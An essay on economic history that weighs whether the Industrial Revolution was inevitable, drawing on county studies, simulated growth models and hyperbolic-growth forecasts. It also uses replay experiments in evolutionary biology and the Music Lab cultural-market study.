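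The measure of skill has a timing problem, since cotton mills were already spreading by the 1790s and could have attracted or trained the mechanics. To get around this, Kelly and colleagues used watchmaking apprenticeship fees from between 1750 and 1780, which were low where many masters competed for apprentices. They hoped that these fees were connected to later textile work only through skill. The estimated effect of skill was, if anything, larger. *The last crusade fighting for the holy land of industrialism* objects that the number of masters could itself have resulted from trade and early industry. This objection seems right.

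*Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2015) had earlier explained about two thirds of the variation in industrial employment across 42 counties with two different variables, the ratio of small farms to large ones and the number of people per acre of farmland. Like the variables discussed above, these describe the poor, crowded north in one way or another, and about forty counties are too few to separate them all reliably.

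Even a perfect study of English counties would leave much of Britain's lead over France unexplained. Every county had the same Parliament, patent law, navy and empire, so comparing counties can't show whether any of these mattered. Nor can it show the effect of the national level of skill. If every county had had half as many mechanics, the regression would have given the same estimate for the effect of skill, because it uses only the differences between counties. Coal may have been cheap enough across England that distance to a mine hardly affected which county mill owners chose, but it could still have given Britain a decisive advantage over France.

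The 41 counties were also not independent cases, because they all had access to the same inventions and West Yorkshire gained some of the industry that Gloucestershire lost. The study is therefore good evidence about where industry settled once the machines existed, but applying it to Britain and France takes two further steps.

Britain seems to have had more skilled mechanics than France. Kelly and colleagues point out that highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper in England, which is why some of them left for France. The evidence that skill also encouraged industry in France is weaker. In their 2015 study, Kelly and colleagues looked at 85 French departments in the late 1820s and found more industry where people were taller. They take height as a sign of better-nourished and more capable workers, but it is a very indirect measure of mechanical skill. Still, the craftsmen's wages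 and migration are better evidence that Britain was the most likely country to industrialise first than the fact that it did.

### Would someone else have invented the machines?

How likely an industrial revolution was depends partly on how replaceable the inventors were. In 1880 the philosopher William James teased the social theorist Herbert Spencer by asking whether, if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in Stratford would have had a duplicate. Inventors do seem more replaceable than playwrights. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases, 85 of which had three or more discoverers. He concluded that innovations become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge has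 built up and enough people are paying attention to the problem.

Suppose that, on average, two people in a generation would reach a certain invention independently, and that their chances are unrelated. The chance that nobody reaches it is then e⁻², or about 14%, so losing any one inventor usually delays the invention rather than preventing it. The machines of the Industrial Revolution fit this pattern fairly well. Besides Senot's lathe and the French attempts at a jenny, Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool-holder around 1750, some forty years before Maudslay did in England and David Wilkinson did in America.

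Lists like these leave out inventions that nobody made when they first became possible. Merton accepted that some discoveries could have come generations or even centuries earlier, because the main ingredients were already there. The jenny looks like one of them, because it would have been profitable from about 1650.

That long wait also affects the answer to "why the eighteenth century?". An invention's hazard rate is the chance per year that somebody makes it, given that nobody has yet. At a constant 3% a year, the jenny would have had a 95% chance of appearing within a century, close to the near-certainty that Crafts had in mind for the years after 1700. But at that rate, the chance that nobody would invent it between 1650 and the mid-1760s was only about 3%. At 1% a year, the chance of so long a wait rises to about a third, but the chance of invention within any one century falls to 63%.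 So if the jenny really was almost certain to be invented by 1800, the hazard rate had probably risen, perhaps because more people were looking for ways to spin faster.

Crafts finds this rise harder to explain than Britain's early industrialisation in general. Britain had secure property rights, good access to the sea and plenty of skilled textile workers, but none of these changed much just before the Industrial Revolution. If the chance of a breakthrough in any given year was small, it didn't need a particular trigger, and nobody could have predicted the decade in which it would happen.

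An invention also needs people who can use it. Vaucanson and Senot had their lathes early, but French industry developed neither lathe. Rostow believed that without Britain, growth would soon have taken off elsewhere in Europe or in the United States, again led by cotton. Mokyr is less certain that it would have happened at all, and thinks that even Britain's growth would have faded without nineteenth-century science. The record of multiple discovery supports Rostow on the machines. It is much weaker evidence that France or the United States would have gone on from the jenny to railways and steady growth, because every country that industrialized later had Britain's example to follow, and often British mechanics to help.

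## Growth models that simulate other possible histories

An economist can write down rules for how an economy grows, add some randomness, and simulate the eighteenth century a thousand times on a computer. Each run is one possible history. If the rules are roughly right, the share of runs in which France industrialises first is an estimate of the ex ante probability of that outcome.

### A race between two countries

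In the simplest model of this kind, two countries are looking for the same decisive invention. The first has a hazard rate of 1/60 a year, so it would take 60 years on average by itself. The second has a hazard rate of 1/120 a year. Together their rate is 1/60 + 1/120 = 1/40 a year, so the average wait until one of them finds the invention is 40 years. The first country wins with probability (1/60) ÷ (1/40), or two thirds.

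The chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years is e^(−t/40). After 200 years this is less than 1%, so the invention is almost certain to arrive, but its date is hard to predict. There is a 5% chance that it comes within about 2 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 120. Even someone who knew both hazard rates exactly could only give a 90% range of about 2 to 120 years, and would name the wrong country one time in three.

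Much of this uncertainty comes from assuming that the outcome depends on a single breakthrough. Suppose instead that a country needs ten smaller inventions in sequence, and that the first country takes an average of six years over each. Its average total is still 60 years, but the 90% range narrows from about 3–180 years to about 33–94 years. If the second country takes twice as long over each step, the first country now finishes before it about 94% of the time. Luck therefore mattered a lot if the Industrial Revolution depended on one or two machines, as Crafts assumed for cotton, and much less if it came from thousands of small improvements by craftsmen.

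### Britain, France and China from 1700

Voigtländer and Voth (2006), in *Why England?*, replaced the single invention with a whole simulated economy. Crafts had suggested that the luck lay in invention, but in their model it comes from the weather. The model works as follows:

1. A good harvest makes food cheap and leaves families with money to spare. A family with just enough to survive spends everything on food, while one with twice as much spends 65% on food and the rest on manufactured goods.
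2. Higher incomes also lead to more investment in machines.
3. More machines means more kinds of machine, each better suited to its task, which makes everyone more productive. An extra 1% of capital raises productivity in manufacturing by 0.44%.
4. Higher productivity raises incomes again, and the cycle repeats.
5. Higher incomes also lead to more people, as Malthus argued, and if the population grows fast enough, it cancels the gain.

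Voigtländer and Voth then calibrated the model by choosing its numbers to match known facts. For England, they used the share of workers in manufacturing in 1700 (23%, excluding services), fluctuations in real wages from 1600 to 1780, and the growth of capital and productivity from 1700 to 1860. They set the starting manufacturing share at 16% for France and 11% for China.

Birth rates also differed between the countries. English couples married later in hard times, so births fell when incomes did. For simplicity, Voigtländer and Voth gave France a constant birth rate of 0.32% a year and China a constant 4%. These rates already allow for ordinary deaths, because people in the model die only of hunger. At 4%, almost any extra income in China soon goes into feeding more people.

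Voigtländer and Voth simulated each country 1,000 times from 1700 to 1850. In the median English run, 49% of workers were in manufacturing by the end, and the real England did better than most of its simulated versions. France averaged 36.5%, and its incomes grew less than half as fast as Britain's. It moved into manufacturing faster than Britain in under 25% of cases. China almost never escaped subsistence. Every British run did better than the best Chinese one, even though Voigtländer and Voth used fairly generous estimates of Chinese incomes. This result counts against Pomeranz's view that the Yangzi delta was level with England.

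They also changed England one feature at a time, with these median results:

| Version of England | Growth of income per head (% a year) | Workers in manufacturing in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 49.1% |
| With China's birth rate | −0.15 | 4.6% |
| With China's starting level | 0.13 | 28.2% |
| Without poor relief | 0.33 | 48.4% |

Births mattered most. With China's birth rate, England would have become poorer.

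The estimate for France changed as the paper developed. An early draft, *Why England?* (2006), estimated that Britain was five times as likely to industrialise as France. A later draft, also called *Why England?*, gave France a less than 30% chance of ending up with a larger share of its workers in manufacturing than Britain, and the published article lowered this to less than 25%. The first figure isn't comparable with the other two because it compares each country's chance of industrialising and comes from a different model, in which industry needs enough customers who can afford mass-produced goods. All three versions put Britain ahead of France and China far behind, and this ranking is more reliable than any of the figures.

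Even 25% is less precise than it looks, because the 1,000 runs vary only the weather. The rules stay fixed, though some of them are doubtful. The figure of 0.44 comes from just four periods of British history, three of them during the Industrial Revolution, and Voigtländer and Voth accept that productivity may have driven investment instead of the other way round. The Chinese result depends heavily on a birth rate taken from the years just before China's modern fall in births, long after 1700. The model also leaves out luck in invention and the copying of machines between countries. Luck in invention would probably have made the race closer, since more luck of any kind tends to help the weaker side.

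### Why a takeoff might be certain

A different kind of model treats the whole world as one economy and asks whether growth had to take off somewhere. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, answer that it did. They think of invention as tinkering. People modify something they already have, or they put two, three or four existing things together, as the first aeroplane combined a glider with a petrol engine. If M is the number of kinds of goods in existence, then in each period it grows by

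M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + α₄C(M,4)]

Here C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, and P × αᵢ is the chance that any one of these combinations produces something useful. The chance is tiny, and smaller still for larger combinations, but it never changes. The number of combinations does change, and very quickly:

| Goods combined | Ways with 10 goods | Ways with 20 goods |
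|---|---|---|
| 1 (modified alone) | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 190 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 210 | 4,845 |
| Total | 385 | 6,195 |

Doubling the number of goods allows 16 times as many combinations and, with the values of α that Koppl and colleagues use, raises the expected number of new goods per period about tenfold. So M rises slowly for a very long time and then sharply, although the process itself hasn't changed. They conclude that takeoff would come "with probability one", without any special cause, and that its arrival in England was "largely accidental".

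The certainty depends on assuming that the number of goods never falls, that P never reaches zero, and that a combination is as likely to be useful when there are a million goods as when there are ten. The last assumption is the most questionable. If most combinations of a million goods were useless, growth might never speed up. And if people could only modify single goods, M would grow at the same slow percentage rate forever.

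The timing of takeoff is much less certain than takeoff itself. In this equation, halving P roughly doubles the time until takeoff. Koppl and colleagues believe the same process has operated for at least 200,000 years, so if P had been 1% lower throughout, takeoff would have come about 2,000 years later.

Koppl and colleagues' claim about place is weaker, because their equation has no countries in it. They also admit that P can vary, since fewer people bother to invent when rulers seize what other people make. They retell a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. After checking that nobody else knew the secret, the emperor had him killed in case the new glass made gold worthless. They reply that even a very low P eventually leads to takeoff. That may be true of the world as a whole, but if P was higher in some countries than in others, those countries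 were more likely to take off first, and it was not just an accident that one of them did.

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (working paper 1999, journal article 2001), the economist Charles Jones gave a more qualified answer. He starts from a similar feedback, in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, higher output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. But land is limited, as Ricardo stressed. If ideas increase output fast enough to make up for this, an industrial revolution comes sooner or later. If they don't, people keep inventing and the population keeps growing, but nobody gets richer. With the numbers Jones thought most plausible, ideas do increase output fast enough.

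The date then depends largely on rewards to inventors, meaning the share of output that goes to people for producing ideas. Jones set this share at 5% for the twentieth century. For earlier periods he worked out what share would make the model match the history of world population, which gave 0.4% for the nineteenth century. He then ran the model with the share stuck at 0.4% for ever. An industrial revolution still happened, but more than 300 years later. (Jones means the worldwide rise in living standards that culminated in the twentieth century, so this is not a delay to Britain's cotton mills.)

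He also compared the twentieth century with the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BC. The number of new ideas per year was about 110,000 times higher, which he split into three factors:

- 108 from the larger population
- 4 from earlier ideas that made new ones easier to find
- 245 from better rewards for inventors

But nobody measured those rewards. The factor of 245 is what remains after accounting for the other two, so it also includes anything else that made people more inventive, such as schools and scientific methods. Some of the values are hard to believe. For 1600 to 1700, the century of Huygens's and Papin's engines, the calculated reward for inventors is zero, only because the world's population grew slowly. Jones's experiment is good evidence that a takeoff can be inevitable and still come centuries early or late, but weak evidence that property rights accounted for the timing.

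### One curve through the whole of history

Some forecasters have left out the mechanism and fitted a curve to the totals. The most famous example is *Doomsday*, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They found that over two thousand years the world population's growth rate had risen as the population grew. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but on their curve each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, for example 100 years, then 50, then 25. These times never add up to more than 200 years, however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which they gave as Friday, 13 November 2026.

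Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that von Foerster chose the day of doomsday as a joke, since it was his birthday. David Roodman, who later worked on the same problem, thinks the year was also tongue in cheek, while Koppl and colleagues think it was a sincere estimate. Time took the equations seriously in its article *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*.

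The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The curve had fitted two thousand years of history, and it did surprisingly well for nearly three more decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and the curve failed in the period that the forecast was about. By the middle of 2023 the formula gave more than 50 billion people, while the World Bank counted 8.06 billion.

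Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tried again with world output, which he thought a better guide than population to how much people can invent. His plain account is Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and the mathematics is in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He borrowed methods that financiers use to value stock options, so that chance events could change the later course of growth. Roughly, in his model

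growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is the world's yearly output, s measures how much of it people put into future growth, and δ is a constant drift, such as the steady loss of old skills. B measures how much faster a larger economy grows. Roodman estimated it at 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

Roodman's data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. For the starting date, he assumes that four million people lived on $400 a year each. He fitted the model to this series and then used it to generate new histories from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty, output takes off before 3000 BCE, while in others it has not taken off by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early case somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed. He puts the chance that a history never takes off at about one in a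 hundred million. As in the two-country race, the event is practically certain but its date is uncertain, here by more than 8,000 years.

Roodman also checked whether the Industrial Revolution would have been a surprise. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and actual output was again higher than in over 90% of the simulations. Three such high results in a row are unlikely to be luck, and Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century had broken with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, output has been low compared with the simulations, because growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

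Like von Foerster's curve, Roodman's reaches infinity. When the model started from output in 2019, the median date for this "explosion" was 2047, give or take 16 years for errors in fitting the model. Other reasonable choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060. An alternative series of historical output, which stopped in 2000, gave 2022.

The estimate of 2047 dates from 2020, and growth has not sped up since. According to the International Monetary Fund, world output fell by about 3% in 2020, rose by more than 6% in 2021 and then grew by a little over 3% a year up to 2025, even though AI improved very quickly during that time. The smooth version of Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion, in 1990 dollars, in 2037. To reach that level by then, output would have to grow by nearly 16% a year from 2025. If Roodman's estimate of B still held, restarting the calculation from 2025 would move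 the median to about 2050. Refitting the model would probably make it later still, because several more years of steady growth would lower B.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thought the economy might either grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources to a related model and let production use them up, output rose sharply and then crashed. His interpretation is reasonable, but a forecaster who accepts it can say very little about when the next big change will come, or even whether it will be growth or collapse.

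### One long acceleration or several separate ones

The economist Robin Hanson had fitted the same kind of data differently in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He divides history into three "modes", which he calls hunting, farming and industry. The economy grows exponentially within each mode, with a constant doubling time, and growth speeds up when a faster mode overtakes a slower one.

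This can look sudden even if each sector's growth rate stays constant. Suppose an economy worth a million units grows by 0.1% a year, while a new sector worth one unit grows by 3%. After 384 years the new sector is still only about 6% of the size of the old economy, but a century later it has caught up. Someone who watched only the total would see a long period of slow growth and then a sudden acceleration, while someone who had measured the new sector could have predicted the date quite well.

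Hanson estimated that each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before, and from this tentatively suggested that another mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. A few months before the first version of the paper, Hanson (1998) had forecast in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a new mode would appear within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. Such a large difference between the forecasts is unsurprising, since there have been only two changes of mode to extrapolate from.

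If history is one long acceleration, as in Roodman's model, growth should be speeding up now, and the fact that it isn't is evidence against an early explosion. In Hanson's model, history consists of separate modes, and growth can stay at about 3% a year until shortly before it jumps, so the recent lack of acceleration is little evidence for or against an early explosion.

The evidence that could decide between them is very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily since the start of farming. Many growth models rely on population figures that the economist Michael Kremer collected in 1993. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thought a single change around the time of the Industrial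 Revolution fitted the data at least as well as steady acceleration.

An error in a single estimate could make ancient population growth appear to accelerate when it actually slowed. Kremer's figures, as Jones reprints them, are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. But if the population in AD 1 was 255 million, or 50% higher, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. An error that large is quite possible, since the stated uncertainty for AD 1 in one widely used database is plus or minus 75%, according to Roodman.

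Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted this point but not Garfinkel's conclusion. He argued that dropping the figures for AD 1 weakens the evidence for steady acceleration but doesn't strengthen the evidence for sudden jumps. In his view, the idea that farming and industry were separate jumps is itself partly folklore and relies on the same sort of guesswork. A model with three exponentials also has about twice as many adjustable numbers as Roodman's, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. After 1500, where the data are better, growth rose over several centuries, and Christiano thought three exponentials fitted this rise very badly.

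Garfinkel is right about the ancient data, and Christiano is right that discarding them does not help the other side. The later data are not decisive either. Crafts's estimates, reprinted by Voigtländer and Voth, put Britain's output growth at about 1% a year from 1760 to 1800, 2% from 1801 to 1831 and 2.5% from 1831 to 1860. That could be a steady acceleration or a small, fast-growing industrial sector taking over from a slow-growing one.

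Two newer attempts support breaks in the growth trend. Yakovenko, a physicist, fitted new curves to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found a sharp change around 1693, when growth roughly quadrupled in speed. Growth followed a curve like von Foerster's only between 1700 and 2000. He expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in about 2030, 2% above the 2023 figure, but this forecast also extrapolates from a fitted curve. His estimates for earlier periods also have the weaknesses Garfinkel described.

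The other attempt concerns productivity, the output that people get from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, as in 100, 101, 102, rather than by equal percentages. The yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that it gives useful long-term forecasts. If they are right, the percentage growth rate falls between steps and will accelerate again only if there is another step. Three irregularly spaced steps give little basis for predicting when the next will come.

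### Whether the models test inevitability or assume it

Charles Jones compared several earlier growth models on whether they make takeoff inevitable. In some of them, such as those by Oded Galor and David Weil and by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, forces at work from the beginning of time lead to something like an industrial revolution. In one by Robert Lucas, growth doesn't take off until an outside shock raises the return on investing in skills. Both kinds of model were built to reproduce the same history and can do so, so a good fit to that history doesn't show that takeoff was inevitable. Roodman points out that Hanson's model also has takeoff built in, since the beginnings of farming and industry are already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and need only time.

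Roodman's results can change greatly with the choice of data. The one-in-a-hundred-million chance that takeoff never happens comes from starting in 10,000 BCE. When he started in 1 million BCE instead, that chance rose to 97.8%. Of 99 simulated histories, one took off and the rest declined. This version added three very early estimates, based on population figures from a 1960 magazine article, and used yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950.

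Roodman offered two explanations. One is that humanity was extremely lucky, and that only the lucky histories contain people who can study growth. The other is that the model is wrong because it applies the same rule to early humans and modern economies. He preferred to start the model in 10,000 BCE, partly because language had by then changed how ideas spread. That seems sensible, but the model then can't be used to determine whether takeoff was likely from the start of human history. At most, it suggests that takeoff was likely once people had language and were beginning to farm.

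Voigtländer and Voth's model comes closer to a real test, because the same rules produce growth in England and stagnation in China. Industrialisation is not built into the model, although China's birth rate nearly rules it out there. Roodman's check on 1820 is also a fair test, since it uses only data up to 1700. It suggests that growth as fast as that seen by 1820 was unlikely.

Parts of the world that developed separately would provide a better test, because each would be a more or less independent run. Roodman considered fitting his model to the Americas before Europeans arrived. But his main source has only seven population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1500, which he judged too few and too uncertain to use.

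## Experiments that run history more than once

Economic historians have only one past to study, but biologists can restart the same population and see whether the outcome is the same. The idea comes from Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989), which describes a thought experiment about replaying life's tape. Gould doubted that anything like humans would appear even in a million replays, because small early accidents would change the course of evolution. He also thought nobody could ever do the experiment.

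Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, came to the opposite view. He thinks natural selection arrives at the same few solutions again and again, so that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, gives the example of the rotating motor that drives the tails of swimming microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two very old groups of single-celled organisms, evolved this motor independently.

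Islands offer a rough version of Gould's replay. Small lizards called anoles live on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. On each island, the anoles that run along the ground have long legs and the ones that live on twigs have short legs. The biologist Zachary Blount, writing in American Scientist (2017), explains that a twig lizard's closest relatives are usually other kinds of lizard on its own island, so the same body types must have evolved several times.

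Counterexamples are just as easy to find. Blount and colleagues point to New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats. Its animals were unlike those anywhere else, and included flightless parrots, giant eagles and a bat that scurries on the ground like a mouse. Lists of this kind can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how many cases are missing from them. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, for example, but we don't know how many other predators lived in similar conditions and never evolved them. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know how many attempts were made.

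A replay experiment can take three forms:

- **Parallel replay.** Identical populations evolve side by side in identical conditions.
- **Replay from frozen samples.** Biologists freeze samples of a population as it evolves, then thaw samples from different dates and let them evolve again. If an outcome returns only from samples after a certain date, something had happened by then that made it more likely.
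- **Different histories, same environment.** Populations that have evolved separately move to one new environment. If they end up alike, their different pasts made little difference.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest parallel replay began in 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski put identical *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, into twelve flasks of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold over between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, and the frozen bacteria stay alive. The experiment had reached 75,000 generations when it moved to Texas (UT Austin, 2022), and it had run for another 7,000 by the time it went back to Michigan (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*).

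Evolution went mostly the same way in every flask. All twelve populations came to grow much faster than their ancestor, with rapid gains at first and slower ones later. By generation 60,000, they were growing at nearly the same rate. All of them evolved larger cells. Mutations built up in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same point in the DNA. One subtler difference was that half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

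But one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, the acid that gives orange juice its tang. Lenski had included citrate in the broth to help the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present, and biologists treat this inability as one of the species' defining traits. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask was much cloudier than the others because its bacteria were growing on citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, confirmed that after 30 years no other population had done this.

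This could have been luck, a very rare mutation that might have happened in any flask at any time, or the population's earlier history might have made the change easier. Blount, then a student of Lenski's, tested the two explanations by thawing cells from 16 points in that population's past and letting them evolve again, thousands of times. Over nearly three years he tested more than 40 trillion cells. Growth on citrate evolved again 17 times, always in cells from generation 20,000 or later. If a quarter of the attempts had used earlier cells and all cells had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of this pattern would have been less than 1%. Later cells also mutated to use citrate at a much higher rate.

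Biologists have since worked out most of what happened, and American Scientist gives the sequence:

1. Early on, a mutant grew faster on glucose but leaked acetate, the acid in vinegar, into the broth.
2. Just before generation 20,000, another mutant began eating this acetate before the glucose had run out.
3. Two further mutations made some of its descendants better at living on acetate. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same set of chemical reactions, so these bacteria were by chance also ready for citrate.
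4. At around generation 31,000, a copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA. This switched on a gene for bringing citrate into the cell when oxygen was present, and the bacteria could grow on citrate weakly.
5. More mutations improved the trait until citrate users took over the flask.

Several other populations had one or both of the first two acetate mutations, but none had all three. Without the third, being able to take in citrate would have harmed the cells. Natural selection couldn't have favoured any of these mutations for helping cells use citrate, because that benefit came only at the end of the sequence.

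Timing also mattered. Leon and colleagues found that citrate use would have helped the original ancestor slightly. But at that stage, mutants that were better at using glucose were spreading so fast that a slightly improved citrate user could not have competed with them. The trait then became harmful for thousands of generations, and by the time it was useful again, competition had weakened.

The probability of citrate growth therefore changed as the experiment went on. In 1988 it was very low in every flask. By generation 20,000 it was higher in one flask but still low, since Blount got only about one success per 2.4 trillion cells. After the duplication, natural selection was almost certain to improve the trait. The correct forecast would have been different at each stage, even for someone who understood the bacteria perfectly.

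One success in twelve runs is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%, so the experiment measures the odds poorly. The rarity of citrate growth also depended on the conditions in Lenski's flasks. Other biologists later got citrate users much sooner by applying strong, sustained selection for the trait, which greatly raised its hazard rate. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, considers the resulting dispute more about semantics than science.

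An early leader does not always win. In another of the same experiment's twelve populations, one lineage died out although its cells had been fitter than those of the lineage that eventually won. When biologists reran the contest from frozen samples, the eventual winners were more likely to produce large improvements later. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025) suggests that early leaders usually do win, since short-term fitness largely, but not entirely, predicted which yeasts won in the long term.

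### When a different past stops mattering

In the best-known test of how different histories affect later evolution, biologists took one cell line from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They started three new populations from each line and fed them maltose, another sugar. The lines had adapted to glucose in different ways, and at first they varied widely in how well they grew on maltose. After 1,000 generations on maltose, most of that variation had disappeared.

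Populations converge less when they start out more different. For example, *E. coli* strains from different host animals adapted to a glucose broth at noticeably different speeds. Even populations that start out identical sometimes diverge, as when five populations of algae in air rich in carbon dioxide adapted in two starkly different ways.

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of 17 species, including viruses, bacteria and yeasts. Parallel replays were used in 35 studies, frozen samples in 5, and comparisons of populations with different histories in 14, with some studies using more than one design. The populations usually improved in the same general direction, but they were less alike in the traits behind the improvement and even less alike in the exact mutations. Populations with similar fitness in their usual environment often differed in fitness in a new one. The reviewers chose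 the studies for variety, not at random, so we can't use them to estimate what percentage of evolution is repeatable.

Recent results fit the same pattern. *Beyond fixation* (2026) describes populations that had long evolved under one of two selection regimes and were then switched to the other. They came to resemble populations that had been under the second regime all along, and each replicate took much the same genetic route. The paper presents this as strong evidence against a dominant role for contingency. But these populations still carried the genetic variants they needed, so selection only had to make those variants common again. The citrate users needed a new and very rare mutation, and history mattered much more in their case.

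More distant relatives again converged less. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026) followed two yeast species for 10,000 generations and found that they adapted in similar ways but by different routes. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) found that the past can also limit how many new forms *E. coli* evolves.

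### Eight versions of the same music chart

Unlike bacteria, people can copy each other's choices, which gives early accidents another way to grow. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured this effect by running several copies of the same small market at once. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download any they liked. The bands were so obscure that neither a student radio DJ nor the music editor of a popular youth website recognised any of them.

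The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. One group saw only band and song names, so its members chose independently. The other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The team ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them ranked by popularity, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

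A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality. "Quality" here means only how much this audience liked the song when nobody influenced them. Quality only partly determined how well a song did in the eight worlds:

- The best songs rarely did badly.
- The worst songs rarely did well.
- Songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another, Salganik told the radio station KWIT (2014). In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent group. The differences between worlds and the gap between popular and unpopular songs were both larger when the site ranked the songs.

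Some of this variation would have occurred without any influence, because the songs got few downloads. In the second experiment, the average song got only about 21 per world. Salganik and colleagues allowed for this by splitting the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measuring how much the halves differed. The worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did.

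Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the data and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected only the decision to listen, so visitors did not necessarily come to like the popular songs more. This still made a large difference, because the typical visitor listened to just one song, and songs with few early downloads were rarely heard.

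Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to pick hits because part of the outcome is still undetermined when they make their predictions. No one could have predicted which world would favour "Lockdown" by knowing more about the songs or the audience. Someone who saw only one world's final chart would have taken it for a record of public taste, and mistakes like this contribute to hindsight bias.

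The experiment probably understates how strongly people influence each other, because Music Lab had no advertising, critics or conversations between friends. It may also have ended too early for some good songs to recover from a bad start. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how they could. If enough people choose on quality rather than popularity, a better option gains ground, which gives others a reason to choose it too. In Music Lab, though, the differences between the worlds had levelled off well before the last visitors arrived.

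### Why a stable outcome can still be an accident

Pólya's urn shows how a market can be unpredictable at first and still settle down. The urn starts with one red ball and one of another colour, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The first draw changes the share of red from a half to either two thirds or one third, but once there are 1,000 balls, adding another changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles down in each run, but it could settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

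In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur used urns of this kind to describe competition between technologies. Many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, a property he called increasing returns. Makers learn to build them better and more cheaply, and users find more spare parts, software and people who know how the technology works. Each adoption is like an extra ball in the urn.

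How predictable the result is depends on what is in the urn at the start:

| Balls at the start | Chance that red ends up in the majority | 90% range for red's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 50% | 5–95% |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 50% | 32–68% |
| 2 red, 1 blue | 75% | 22–97% |
| 20 red, 10 blue | 97% | 52–80% |

Red has the same two-to-one advantage in the last two rows, but with 30 balls the first few draws can hardly change it. A forecaster can therefore do well when one option starts with a large advantage that a few early choices are unlikely to overturn, and badly when the options are close or hardly anyone has chosen yet. This is why the success of the best and worst Music Lab songs was easier to predict than that of the middling ones.

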